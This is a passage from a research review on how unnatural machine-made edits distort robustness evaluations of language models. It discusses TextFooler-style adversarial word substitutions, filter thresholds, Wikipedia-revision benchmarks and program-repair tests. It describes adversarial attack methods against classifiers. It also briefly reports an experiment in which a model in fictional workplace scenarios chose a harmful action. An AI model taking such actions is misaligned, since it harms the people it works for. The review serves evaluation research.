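In the older results, size alone doesn't appear to solve the problem. In the mathematics study, the gap between common and rare wording was 5.2 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 7.6 for the largest. In FreqBLiMP's comparison of sentence probabilities, the larger base model lost more accuracy than the smaller one in the Gemma and Qwen families, and less in the Llama family. Newer models may still do better because they were trained on more text or can reason about an unfamiliar word before answering. Evaluators could easily test whether missing vocabulary is the cause by asking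 the model to define each rare word before giving it the question. If it defines them correctly and still fails the question, that explanation is unlikely.

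## How much of the drop remains when machine-made edits are kept fluent?

Evaluators can keep automatic edits fluent by having a program propose many edits and rejecting those that fail a threshold on perplexity, grammar or similarity to the original, or by having a language model write the new words in context. In the best-known filtering experiment, the share of correct answers that an attack could overturn fell from about 90% to about 10%. But the filters removed edits that changed the meaning as well as those in bad English, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from better fluency.

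### Four requirements for an edit

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler and reported that its edits preserved meaning and grammar. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested that claim for TextFooler and an earlier attack, Genetic. It first separated four requirements that an edit may have to meet, and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

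- Meaning: the edit must not change what the text says. "A winter's day" fails.
- Grammar: the edit must not add errors. "Shall I compares thee" fails.
- Overlap: the edited text must share most of its characters with the original. A line full of stray letters and symbols fails.
- Non-suspicion: a reader must not suspect that somebody altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails, because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

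Naturalness covers grammar and non-suspicion. An edit can meet both and still change the meaning, as "a winter's day" does.

TextFooler and Genetic both did poorly at preserving meaning. Ten people judged each pair of texts on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant they agreed the edit had preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Genetic 2.70. Morris and colleagues think earlier studies got better results because their raters judged whether the two texts were "similar", and people tend to say yes when two long texts differ by only a few words.

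According to the grammar checker LanguageTool, 38% of the perturbations introduced grammatical errors. This figure matches TextFooler's average over five datasets, where the rate ranged from 20.1% on short inference questions to 61.2% on Yelp reviews. Longer texts have more words to change, so the program has more chances to make a mistake. People rarely make some of these errors. For example, "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", occurred 20 times in the original texts and 294 times in the edited ones.

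In the test of non-suspicion, people read a mix of original and edited sentences from film reviews and judged which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Setting the thresholds from human judgement

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, with limits based on human ratings:

1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. People agreed, on average, once the cosine similarity of the word vectors reached about 0.9, so that became the limit. TextFooler's own limit was 0.5.
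2. With the word limit in place, they generated edited texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 texts at each level. The average rating reached "agree" at 0.98.
3. They added LanguageTool and rejected any edit that introduced an error it could detect.

One negative film review praised the film's "clever bits". TextFooler changed the phrase to "clever smithereens", and the stricter version changed it to "clever traits". Both edits made the classifier label the review positive.

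The table shows how often each version turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The classifiers were all BERT models, and BERT dates from 2018. IMDB and Yelp contain whole reviews, MR contains single sentences from film reviews, and SNLI and MNLI contain inference questions.

| Dataset | TextFooler's success (%) | Stricter version's success (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 71.1 |
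| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 87.9 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 76.0 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 87.3 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 80.3 |

An attack's success rate is the share of the classifier's correct answers that it overturns, so the drop in accuracy equals that rate multiplied by the classifier's accuracy on the originals. With 95% accuracy on the originals, the success rates for MR would mean a drop of about 82 percentage points for TextFooler and 10 for the stricter version. Both are worst-case figures, because the program searches for the most damaging edit to each item and skips items the classifier already gets wrong, so no answer can change from wrong to right and offset the losses.

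The stricter edits looked better. They averaged about 4 for meaning on all three datasets that people judged, and people's success at spotting altered sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. That is still above chance, so some of the remaining failures may also come from odd text.

### Why the fall doesn't isolate fluency

Only one of the three limits, the grammar check, directly concerns fluency, and it had almost no effect. Morris and colleagues removed one limit at a time and reran the attack. The table gives the average success rate over the five datasets.

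| Limits in force | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| All three | 10.3 |
| All except the grammar check | 11.4 |
| All except the sentence-similarity limit | 34.4 |
| All except the word-similarity limit | 73.4 |

Without the word limit, the attack succeeded 73% of the time even though every edited text had passed the grammar check, so most of the fall came from limits meant to protect meaning. This would make sense if many of TextFooler's successful edits changed the correct answer. In one published example, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", so a different classification was reasonable.

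These results don't rule out an effect of fluency, because LanguageTool is a weak test of it. Chiang and Lee found that it misses most wrong verb forms, and it doesn't flag "clever smithereens". The word-similarity limit does reject "smithereens", so it removes some unnatural wording as a side effect of protecting meaning. The results don't show how much of the limit's effect came from each. Chiang and Lee recommend testing every filter on deliberately damaged text before relying on it, since grammar checkers and similarity scores may behave differently on sentences that nobody would write.

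There is a further problem, which would arise even with perfect filters. A stricter limit leaves the program fewer edits to try. If each permitted edit has a chance f of changing the answer, independently of the others, and the program can try k of them, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Suppose each edit independently has a 3% chance of succeeding (f = 3%). An attack that can try 100 edits per item then succeeds on 95% of the items. If the filter leaves only five edits, the attack succeeds on 14%, even though those five are as harmful as the ones removed.

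The stricter limits left the program fewer substitutions to test. On the MR sentences, the stricter version tested an average of 27 altered texts per item, compared with 77 for TextFooler. Ranking the words by influence takes about 20 of these tests for a sentence of average length, which leaves roughly 7 tests of actual substitutions for the stricter version and 57 for TextFooler. A larger search helped little because the limits permitted few edits. When Morris and colleagues kept the strict limits but switched to Genetic's search method, the program ran more than 4,400 tests per item, and its success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

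To isolate the effect of fluency, an evaluator would have to choose the edits without looking at the model's answers, give each item the same number of fluent and clumsy edits, and ensure that both kinds preserve meaning equally well. The success rate of a search for edits that change the model's answers can't replace this comparison, however well the edits are filtered.

### Drifting away from the original

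Small details of a filter can matter as much as its threshold. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, noticed that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so each swap can pass the similarity test while the text drifts further from the original. When they made the program compare every version with the original, at the same nominal threshold, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With somewhat stricter limits on words and sentences, it fell to 7.5% and 11.1%, close to the results from Morris and colleagues.

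Hauser and colleagues also asked people to judge single word changes. Even for TextFooler, which did best, people at least "somewhat agreed" that only 24% of the changes they saw in context preserved the meaning. An attack usually changes several words, and every change has to be acceptable, so Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

That estimate is too severe for a test that only requires the correct label to stay the same. Replacing a word can slightly change a review's meaning without changing its verdict. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave TextFooler's altered texts their original label 86% of the time.

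Generating replacement words with a language model, the other route to fluency, can also change the meaning. BERT-Attack uses a masked language model's suggestions, which are fairly ordinary words. On Yelp, its median replacement had occurred 3,398 times in the training data, compared with 4,521 for the words it replaced and only 19 for TextFooler's median replacement. BERT-Attack still overturned 93.5% of the classifier's correct answers, slightly more than TextFooler, so rare words are evidently not necessary for a high success rate. But people accepted only 7% of BERT-Attack's changes in context. Many of its successes therefore probably came from edits that changed the review's verdict.

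When Hauser and colleagues added a modest limit on word similarity, BERT-Attack's success rate on Yelp fell to 49.5%. The success rate of BAE, which also uses a masked language model but has a strict limit on sentence similarity, fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Very few words suggested by the masked language model met both similarity limits. As in the experiment by Morris and colleagues, a success rate near zero may mean that the classifier is robust or that the program had almost no substitutions left to try.

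### Filtering by people

Human judges can catch bad edits that automatic filters miss. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used them to build a benchmark from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They applied a range of attacks to three classifiers, as stand-ins for the models they would test later. They kept only the edits that fooled all three and discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then labelled each remaining item, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four chose the original label.

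About 90% of the machine-made items failed somewhere in this process. The paper's abstract describes them as edits that changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but its breakdown shows that many failed for a different reason. The automatic steps removed 60% to 80% of the items, many of them because they didn't fool all three classifiers, which is not a fault in the text. Of the items that people saw, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label. At the middle of each range, 1,000 machine-made items would leave 300 for the annotators, who would reject 180, or about 60%, and keep 120. That rejection rate is still very high, and it is a reason to distrust any attack that nobody has checked by hand.

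The annotators filtered for correct labels, not natural wording, so typing errors and bad grammar stayed in the benchmark as long as people agreed on the answer. One item, for example, contains "hu ge" for "huge". The attack that makes typing errors did best under this filter. On MNLI, its success rate after filtering was 8.9%, compared with 1.6% for TextFooler. Readers can usually recover a misspelt word but not a badly chosen one. About a third of the finished benchmark never went through these annotators, because it consists of examples that people had written or of distracting additions, such as random web addresses, which the researchers assumed to be harmless.

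Models did badly on the remaining items. ELECTRA, a model from 2020, averaged 93.2 on GLUE and 41.7 on the new benchmark. The best model, DeBERTa, averaged 92.7 and 60.9. These gaps of 51 and 32 points can't be used to estimate the drop from fluent, label-preserving edits, because about two-thirds of the benchmark is machine-made edits that had already fooled three similar models. The rest is human-written examples and distracting additions. If a model fails on 5% of valid edits, and its failures overlap heavily with those of the three models, it may fail on half of the edits selected this way.

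The success rates after filtering, by contrast, are too low, because Wang and colleagues count every rejected edit as a failed attack, including valid edits that fooled only one or two of the classifiers. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, filtering cut TextFooler's rate from 95.4% to 9.0%, so the 9.0% is best read as a lower limit on how often TextFooler found a genuine failure.

### Filters change which items are left

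Even a fluency filter that ignores the model's answers affects the measured drop, because some items are easier to edit fluently than others. If an evaluator edits 1,000 film reviews and the filter accepts 400 of the edits, the drop is measured only on those 400 reviews, which may not be representative of the full set.

| Reviews | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on edited versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
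| All 1,000 | 90 | 75 |
| The 400 that pass the filter | 97 | 88 |

The 400 surviving reviews were mostly short and plain. The model got 97% of their originals right but only 88% of the edited versions, a drop of 9 points. Comparing the 88% with the published accuracy of 90% would make the drop appear to be only 2 points, so evaluators have to recompute accuracy on the originals of the surviving items.

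Comparing accuracy on the edited reviews with accuracy on the whole original set can also overstate the drop. Long reviews tend to pass a perplexity limit, since one odd word hardly changes the average. Suppose the model gets 90% of all the originals right but only 84% of the long ones. If it scores 80% on the edited long reviews, the drop is 4 points, but comparing with the whole set would make it look like 10.

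In the table, the drop is 15 points before filtering and 9 after, even with the baseline recomputed. The 6-point difference may not all come from clumsy wording, because the two drops were measured on different sets of reviews. Accuracy on the 600 rejected reviews fell from about 85% to 66%, but these reviews were harder from the start, so the model might have lost more on them even with fluent edits. To isolate the effect of wording, the evaluator would need both a fluent and a clumsy edit of the same 400 reviews. The corrected drop of 9 points also applies only to reviews like the ones that passed. The results on mathematics problems in the study by Lu and colleagues have the same limitation, because the annotators' check removed nearly half of the problems.

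### How strict does a filter have to be?

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) needed a very strict filter for simple edits in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*. They tested whether language models' explanations mention the words that influenced their answers. To find those words, they inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and checked whether the answer changed.

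Most of the resulting sentences were very unnatural. Siegel and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, score them for naturalness and first considered keeping the best 20%. They read through those and found many still highly unnatural, so they kept only the best 5%. They used 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets, which implies at least 400,000 candidates per dataset. A relative cut-off guarantees very little when nearly all the candidates are bad, so they had to read the sentences to decide where to set it.

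Most of the surviving insertions barely changed the models' predictions. On one set of common-sense questions, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen's answer. The study doesn't compare this with the rate for the rejected 95%. Natural insertions may also have little effect for a reason unrelated to fluency, since an adjective that fits well often adds little information.

Some of the effects were still large. One item asked whether an older man sweeping the ground was outdoors, given a description in which another person was entering a building. Qwen's model gave "neutral", meaning that the description doesn't settle the question, a probability of 99.8%. After the program changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. Neither a change in the correct answer nor strange wording is likely to explain this shift, because the building's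 colour has no bearing on the question and the edited sentence is ordinary English. The dataset's official answer was "entailment", so the edit turned a wrong answer into a right one, which would cancel out a loss elsewhere when the accuracy drop is calculated.

### Editors that write in context

A trained editor can avoid much of this waste. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) built one in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* to test attribution methods, which score how much each word contributed to a model's answer. Researchers usually test these scores by deleting or masking the top-scoring words and checking whether the answer changes. As in a perturbation test, the answer may change because those words mattered or because the model handles text with gaps poorly.

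Their editor is a language model with extra training. For each training example, they hid between 5% and 50% of a text's tokens, supplied its label, and taught the model to reproduce the original. To edit a new text, they hid its top-scoring 10% of tokens and gave the editor a different label, so it would fill the gaps with words that suited the new label. If the tested model's answer didn't change, they hid another 10%, up to half of the text.

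They then counted an edited text as out of distribution if its average surprisal under the tested model exceeded the 99th percentile for 200 original texts. The table shows how often this happened for film-review sentences, as a range over three attribution methods. The instruction-tuned model is Gemma-2b as Google released it for general use, and the fine-tuned model is Gemma-2b after further training on the classification task.

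| How the words were replaced | Out of distribution, instruction-tuned model (%) | Out of distribution, fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained editors | 1.3–10.9 | 0.4–2.0 |
| Deleted | 19.9–81.4 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Replaced by a mask token | 93.3–98.5 | 0.0–0.5 |
| Replaced by an "unknown word" token | 97.3–99.8 | 0.6–1.8 |

For the instruction-tuned model, nearly all of the editors' texts were within the normal range, compared with almost none of the masked texts. The choice of perturbation method also affected how the attribution methods ranked with this model. The three editors produced similar rankings, while those from deletion and masking agreed poorly with one another and with the editors'.

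The last column needs more care, because a review with half its words masked is hardly normal text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes in style because the model loses some of its general knowledge of language. That may make it more tolerant of damaged text, but it also makes its surprisal a poor measure of naturalness. An evaluator testing a fine-tuned classifier should use a different model to score the edits.

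The test also sets only an upper limit, so it can't detect text that is too predictable. An average over the whole text can miss a single bad word, as it did in the challenge sets that Arora and colleagues examined. The low percentages show that the editors avoided severe damage, but not that a reader would find every sentence natural.

These edits are meant to change the right answer, so they are not perturbations. The same tool could produce perturbations if the evaluator supplied the original label instead. A positive label would then favor "superb" over "terrible" for the gap in "The cast is ___", whereas an ordinary masked model has no label to guide its choice. People would still need to check the labels, because the edited text may not match the label supplied.

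### When unnatural edits hide an effect

Unnatural text can make a measured effect look too small as well as too large. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a sentence in the reasoning a model writes before answering, such as an expression of doubt, influences its final decision. The obvious experiment is to insert such a sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether its decisions change.

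The researchers compared two sources for the inserted sentences. Some came from outside the current reasoning. The researchers wrote these by hand or took them from another model's reasoning or a different run of the same model. For the others, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and kept the continuations that expressed the intended meaning. The model might well have written these resampled sentences there on its own.

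In two fictional workplace scenarios, the handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on how often the model chose a harmful action. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases they eliminated the action. A researcher who had used only handwritten sentences could have concluded that expressions of doubt do not affect the decision.

Macar and colleagues also examined the text right after each inserted sentence. In one scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 25% to 28% of the handwritten and borrowed sentences, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. But it changed its plan about equally often, after 62% to 65% of the handwritten and borrowed sentences and 67% of the resampled ones. Many of the handwritten and borrowed sentences therefore had an effect that disappeared before the final decision, perhaps because the model returned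 to its earlier reasoning.

Low probability alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, so that it could choose likely ones, but these still had less effect than the resampled sentences. A sentence can be fluent and fairly probable without being the kind the model would generate at that point.

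The resampled sentences may have worked better because they made more pointed objections, not only because their wording was more natural. A typical handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could follow almost anything. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds to a specific guess in the sentence before it. Matching handwritten and resampled sentences for content as well as meaning would help to separate these explanations.

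The main lesson for perturbation tests is that if an evaluator inserts an irrelevant sentence into each question and accuracy doesn't fall, this doesn't prove that the model can ignore irrelevant information. The model may find a sentence easy to disregard because it is clumsy and plainly out of place. A fluent sentence that seems to belong in the question could be much more distracting.

The pattern may not hold for every task. On competition mathematics problems, handwritten insertions changed the model's immediate plan 65% of the time, compared with 55% for resampled ones, and the model ignored handwritten insertions less often (9% against 32%). However, handwritten insertions scored slightly lower on a separate measure of how much the text changed afterward (3.49 out of 5 against 3.84). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context, so a sentence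 from outside can still make sense in the middle of a solution.

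## What do edits that people really make show?

Evaluators can avoid clumsy machine edits by using changes that people have already made. Wikipedia, for example, keeps past versions of its articles, so an evaluator can take a benchmark question about a Wikipedia paragraph and ask it again with a later version of that paragraph. People wrote both versions, so if accuracy falls, clumsy machine wording can't be the reason. However, Wikipedia's editors add facts, remove others and move sentences around without trying to preserve the benchmark's answers, so their edits can make a question harder or change its answer.

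Some benchmarks have no record of edits that people really made. Researchers working on program code and on prompts have instead asked people which machine edits look realistic.

### Real mistakes inserted by a program

In an early study, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) took misspellings and other errors from records of edits to French and German Wikipedia. They built a table of the errors people had made in each word. Translation quality fell when a program replaced every word in the test sentences that had an entry in the table.

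The sentences are unnatural even though people really make each of the mistakes in them. Many people misspell a word now and then, but hardly anyone misspells, in a single sentence, every word that other people have ever misspelled. A test set can therefore be out of distribution simply because it contains too many ordinary mistakes.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) added artificial errors only to the training data and human misspellings only to the test data, and varied the probability that a test word would be misspelled. Training on the artificial errors helped considerably when the test text had many misspellings. This suggests that the two kinds of error are probably hard for a model for some of the same reasons, and that a failure on artificial typing errors is not just a product of the test.

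### Matching benchmark passages to Wikipedia revisions

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used whole paragraphs instead of single words. They worked with reading-comprehension benchmarks, in which a model answers questions about a passage, and built each edited test set as follows:

1. For every Wikipedia article behind the benchmark, they collected all past versions and compared each version with the one before it.
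2. They kept the paragraphs that an editor had modified, provided both versions had more than 500 characters. The older version counted as the original and the newer one as the perturbed text.
3. They looked for the benchmark's passages among the older versions. If a passage had several matches, they picked one at random.
4. They kept a passage if it had at least one question whose accepted answers all still appeared in the newer version. The questions and the answer key stayed the same.
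5. They built a matching set of originals from the same passages and questions, so the two accuracies are comparable.

They did this for nine datasets and tested 42 models. Sixteen were encoder models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once. Wu and colleagues had trained these on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The others were four versions of Flan-T5, an older Google model, and 22 language models, including GPT-4o.

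Wu and colleagues scored the encoders by F1, which measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. They report relative changes, so a fall from 90 to 89.1 is a loss of 1%. The encoders lost between 0.2% and 1.0% on the first version of SQuAD, and between 0.4% and 1.5% on the second, which adds questions that can't be answered from the passage. The largest loss was 3.06%, for ALBERT on the answerable questions alone. On the unanswerable questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.6% to a gain of 1.7%.

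On the complete SQuAD sets, Flan-T5 and the language models did about as well with the edited text as with the original. Falcon-7B lost 5.4% on the second version, but no other model tested lost more than 1.4%, and two models improved slightly on one of the versions.

These losses are much smaller than the drops from word-substitution attacks, but the comparison is unfair because an attack searches for the words that most affect the model's output, while a Wikipedia editor may rewrite a sentence unrelated to the question. If 30% of the edits touch the sentence containing the answer and the rest cause no loss, an average loss of 1% means a loss of about 3% when an edit touches that sentence.

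### Where the failures occurred

To see which edits caused errors, Wu and colleagues found 384 questions in SQuAD 2.0 that at least one encoder had answered correctly with the original passage and wrongly with the edited one. They compared these with 384 questions that all the encoders had answered correctly with both passages. Among the answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes.

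The location of the edit therefore seems to matter a great deal, and its purpose much less. Annotators sorted the edits into eight categories, such as copy editing, added content and vandalism, and found roughly the same mixture in failures and successes. The number of characters changed had almost no correlation with failure. Some improvements to a passage caused errors, and some vandalism led to correct answers. This is indirect evidence against naturalness as the main explanation, since copy editing should make a passage more fluent. Wu and colleagues did not score the naturalness of either version.

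The contrast between 34.5% and 71.5% may also exaggerate the effect of location, because the two groups differ in difficulty. A question counted as a failure if at least one of 16 encoders made an error, and as a success only if all 16 were right twice. If each encoder had an independent 1% chance of making an error on a question, at least one would do so on 15% of questions. In practice their errors overlap, but the successes are still likely to be easier questions with clearer answer sentences.

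Two people then answered the failed questions from the edited passages, and a third settled disagreements. They found the correct answer for 86% of the 210 items left after removing duplicates. The remaining 14%, about 29 items, shouldn't count as evidence against the models without further checking. Some of these questions may have been faulty before the edits, but the annotators saw only the edited passages, so there is no comparable figure for the originals.

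### Edits that change the content

An item can pass this human check and still be harder than the original. One SQuAD passage lists business leaders who studied at the University of Chicago, and the question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO is among them. The answer is Jon Corzine. An editor later added nine names, including a former chief operating officer (COO) of Goldman Sachs, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B changed their answer to the former COO. The edited passage is fluent and Corzine is still the right answer, so the models failed because they now had to tell a CEO from a COO, not because the wording was unfamiliar.

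Another edit changed the wording but very little of the meaning. A passage about a report originally said that certain authors "are responsible for assembling" contributions, and an editor shortened this to "assemble". The question was who is responsible for publishing the material, and neither version contains the answer. Mistral-7B correctly called the question unanswerable with the original passage, but named the coordinating lead authors after the edit. This failure looks much more like a missing invariance. An average over all the edits mixes the two kinds of failure.

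The problem is probably worse in the other seven datasets, where 13 open language models had larger losses. The average relative loss was 3.9% on BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA, 8.6% on TyDi QA, and 11% to 13% on three sets of questions that people wrote to fool a model. It was 22.2% on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural edits severely damage the models' numerical reasoning, but part of the loss may come from wrong answer keys. They checked only that the old answer still appears in the edited passage, which works when the answer is a phrase copied from it. Suppose a DROP question asks how many touchdowns a team scored, and the answer is 3. If an editor adds a missing touchdown, the right answer becomes 4, but a "3" probably still appears somewhere in the match report, so the item stays in the test with the wrong answer. The check is even less useful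 on BoolQ, where the answers are yes or no. The human check covered only SQuAD, so nobody knows how many DROP items have this fault.

Relative losses also look larger on hard datasets, where models start with lower scores. A 3-point drop is 3.3% of a score of 90 but 10% of a score of 30.

### Passages selected for failure

Wu and colleagues also built two challenge sets from SQuAD to see whether newer models fail where the encoders fail. For each pair of passages, a program tried both versions as the "original" and chose the order that produced more encoder failures, so in some pairs the "edited" passage may be the older one. The program then removed every question on which no encoder had failed.

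The table shows the relative change in results between the first version of SQuAD and the challenge set made from it.

| Model | All edited passages (%) | Passages selected for failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | −0.98 | −11.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89 | −8.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38 | −15.61 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.39 | −13.20 |
| Falcon 40B | −0.80 | −9.82 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on the same challenge set fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, a drop of 17 out of 234 questions. These models played no part in the selection, so the losses show that old and new models tend to fail on the same passages. The middle column, not the challenge set, shows how often human edits cause failures, and the losses there are close to zero.

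### Comparison with artificial edits

Wu and colleagues compared human and artificial edits through training. They retrained the encoders on passages with either human edits or one of 13 artificial edits, such as swapping letters, deleting words or substituting synonyms, and tested them again on the human edits. The most direct comparison would have been to apply artificial edits to the same passages and measure the accuracy drop from each kind of edit.

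Training on human edits narrowed the gap between models' scores on original and edited passages, but sometimes largely by lowering scores on the originals. On the first challenge set, DistilBERT, one of the smaller encoders, had an F1 of 70.5 on the originals and 47.6 on the edited passages. After retraining, it had 63.4 and 51.9. The gap shrank by about 11 points, about 7 of which came from the lower score on the originals. The larger DeBERTa model gained 3.1 points on the edited passages and lost only 0.7 on the originals. Reporting only the gap would therefore make DistilBERT's improvement look much larger than it was.

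Training on artificial edits also helped models handle human edits, sometimes more than training on human edits did. Wu and colleagues note that this differs from what Belinkov and Bisk reported for translation, but it agrees with the 2019 translation study. Artificial edits may still not be good test items, because a model can benefit from training examples that are unlike anything it will encounter in use.

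### Asking developers about edits to code

Program code is useful for studying naturalness because an evaluator can run it. If the code passes and fails the same tests before and after an edit, its behaviour has probably not changed. It is much harder to establish that an edit has preserved the meaning of a film review. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied tools that fix bugs. They applied 18 kinds of edit to buggy Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, such as renaming variables, turning "a < b" into "b > a", or replacing one kind of loop with another. A program made all the edits, and people judged them only afterwards.

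Le-Cong and colleagues first interviewed four senior developers to find out what "natural" means for code. Three of the developers were unsure what the word meant. The answers covered 20 themes, and all four developers mentioned readability and coding conventions. Le-Cong and colleagues therefore called an edit unnatural if it makes the code less readable or breaks its conventions.

Ten other developers then judged the edits, with five judging each one. A vote counted as "unnatural" if the developer agreed, even weakly, that the edit did either kind of harm. An edit was labeled natural or unnatural if at least four of the five voted that way, and disputed otherwise. Agreement between the developers was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32.

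This definition is stricter than requiring code to resemble what people write. Working programmers produce plenty of code that could be more readable, so an edit can fail this test and still result in code that looks ordinary.

Two versions of the paper give slightly different totals. The often-quoted figures of 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural match the first version, *Evaluating Program Repair with Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2024), which covered 1,178 edits to 225 bugs. The later version repeats those percentages in its text, but its tables cover 1,098 edits to 220 bugs and give 58.4% and 19.5%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion. The results below come from the later version.

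Developers judged 68 of the 104 edits that restructured whole statements to be unnatural, compared with 136 of 854 changes to names and 10 of 140 changes to expressions. In one of the restructuring edits, the program reversed an "if" and its "else", which left the code correct but buried a simple check under nested conditions.

### How many failures came from unnatural edits?

Le-Cong and colleagues tested seven repair tools on the edited bugs. A patch could be wrong, plausible (it passes the tests but isn't a proper fix) or correct. They counted a result as changed when the patches for the original and edited code fell into different categories. Natural edits caused only 52.4% of the changed results, while unnatural edits caused 24.6%, which the paper calls false alarms.

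The word "only" is misleading here, because natural edits were also not much more than half of the edits.

| Developers' judgement | Share of edits (%) | Share of changed results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58.4 | 52.4 |
| Disputed | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| Unnatural | 19.5 | 24.6 |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives 0.90 for natural edits and 1.26 for unnatural ones, so an unnatural edit was about 1.4 times as likely as a natural one to change a result. If unnatural edits had changed results only as often as natural ones did, there would have been about 10% fewer changes in total. By this estimate, unnaturalness explains a small part of the tools' instability.

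Even that 10% may not all come from unnaturalness, because unnatural edits are more often large. Statement edits often changed results even when developers found them natural. For RepairLLaMA, a tool based on a large language model, natural statement edits changed the result on 8 of 18 bugs, compared with 43 of 192 for natural name changes.

Natural edits can also improve results. With them, RepairLLaMA did worse on 35 bugs and better on 27. Another tool, InCoder, fixed one bug only after the program renamed the variable "ctxt" to "context". The new name was probably more familiar to the model, so the edit may have moved the code closer to its training data.

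### Changes in the rankings

The next table shows the percentage of 204 bugs that each tool fixed correctly, before and after natural edits. All seven tools are much weaker than the coding models of late 2026.

| Tool | Original code (%) | Natural edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RepairLLaMA | 33.3 | 27.1 |
| RewardRepair | 19.6 | 15.2 |
| InCoder | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| Recoder | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| SelfAPR | 14.7 | 12.0 |
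| AlphaRepair | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| SequenceR | 9.8 | 7.6 |

Two pairs of tools change places in the ranking. InCoder starts 3.4 points behind RewardRepair and finishes 0.7 ahead. (The paper's text names SelfAPR as the tool that InCoder overtakes, but the figures it gives match RewardRepair.) AlphaRepair also passes SelfAPR, by 0.3 points. On 204 bugs, 0.7 points is between one and two bugs, so a slightly different sample could easily reverse either change. The size of each tool's loss is more informative than the ranking. InCoder loses almost none of its correct fixes, while RewardRepair loses more than a fifth.

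Removing the unnatural and disputed edits also affected the tools very differently. RepairLLaMA's relative loss of correct fixes was 23.2% with all the edits and 23.1% with only the natural ones, while InCoder's fell from 9.0% to 1.5%. (These figures come from a different table in the paper and don't quite match the one above, which implies losses with natural edits of about 18.6% for RepairLLaMA and 1.9% for InCoder.) Using every edit would have given a roughly correct result for RepairLLaMA but greatly overstated InCoder's weakness.

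Part of RepairLLaMA's loss may also come from memorisation rather than a missing invariance. Defects4J has been public since 2014, so the model may have memorised some of the fixes, and renaming a variable could be enough to prevent recall. Le-Cong and colleagues treat memorisation as part of the robustness problem and don't separate the two.

### Measuring the naturalness of a code edit

Collecting the judgements took about 60 working hours, so Le-Cong and colleagues looked for an automatic substitute. They first tried the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of the edited code alone. Its AUC for separating unnatural from natural edits was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, because edited code scores almost the same as its original (rank correlation 0.96 to 0.99). The score therefore mostly reflects how predictable the method was before the edit.

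They then measured the relative change:

RNC = [H(edited) − H(original)] / H(original),

where H is the cross-entropy and RNC stands for relative naturalness change. If an edit raises H from 1.0 to 1.1, its RNC is 0.10. If another edit raises H from 2.0 to 2.1, its RNC is 0.05. Cross-entropy alone would rank the second edit as the less natural of the two, because 2.1 is more than 1.1.

The AUC depended on the scoring model. It was 0.55 with a model that counts short sequences of tokens, 0.59 with GPT-Neo, 0.66 with BLOOM and 0.70 with Code Llama, the only one of these language models specialised in code. Using the plain difference in cross-entropy instead of the relative one gave AUCs of 0.54 to 0.63.

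An AUC of 0.70 is good enough to compare two large sets of edits, but too weak to decide which items to throw away. When developers disagreed about an edit, the measure also couldn't distinguish those most found natural from those most found unnatural. This may be partly because cross-entropy measures how expected the code is, while the developers judged its readability, and because a badly named variable hardly changes the average cross-entropy over a long method.

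### Realistic kinds of edit and unrealistic examples

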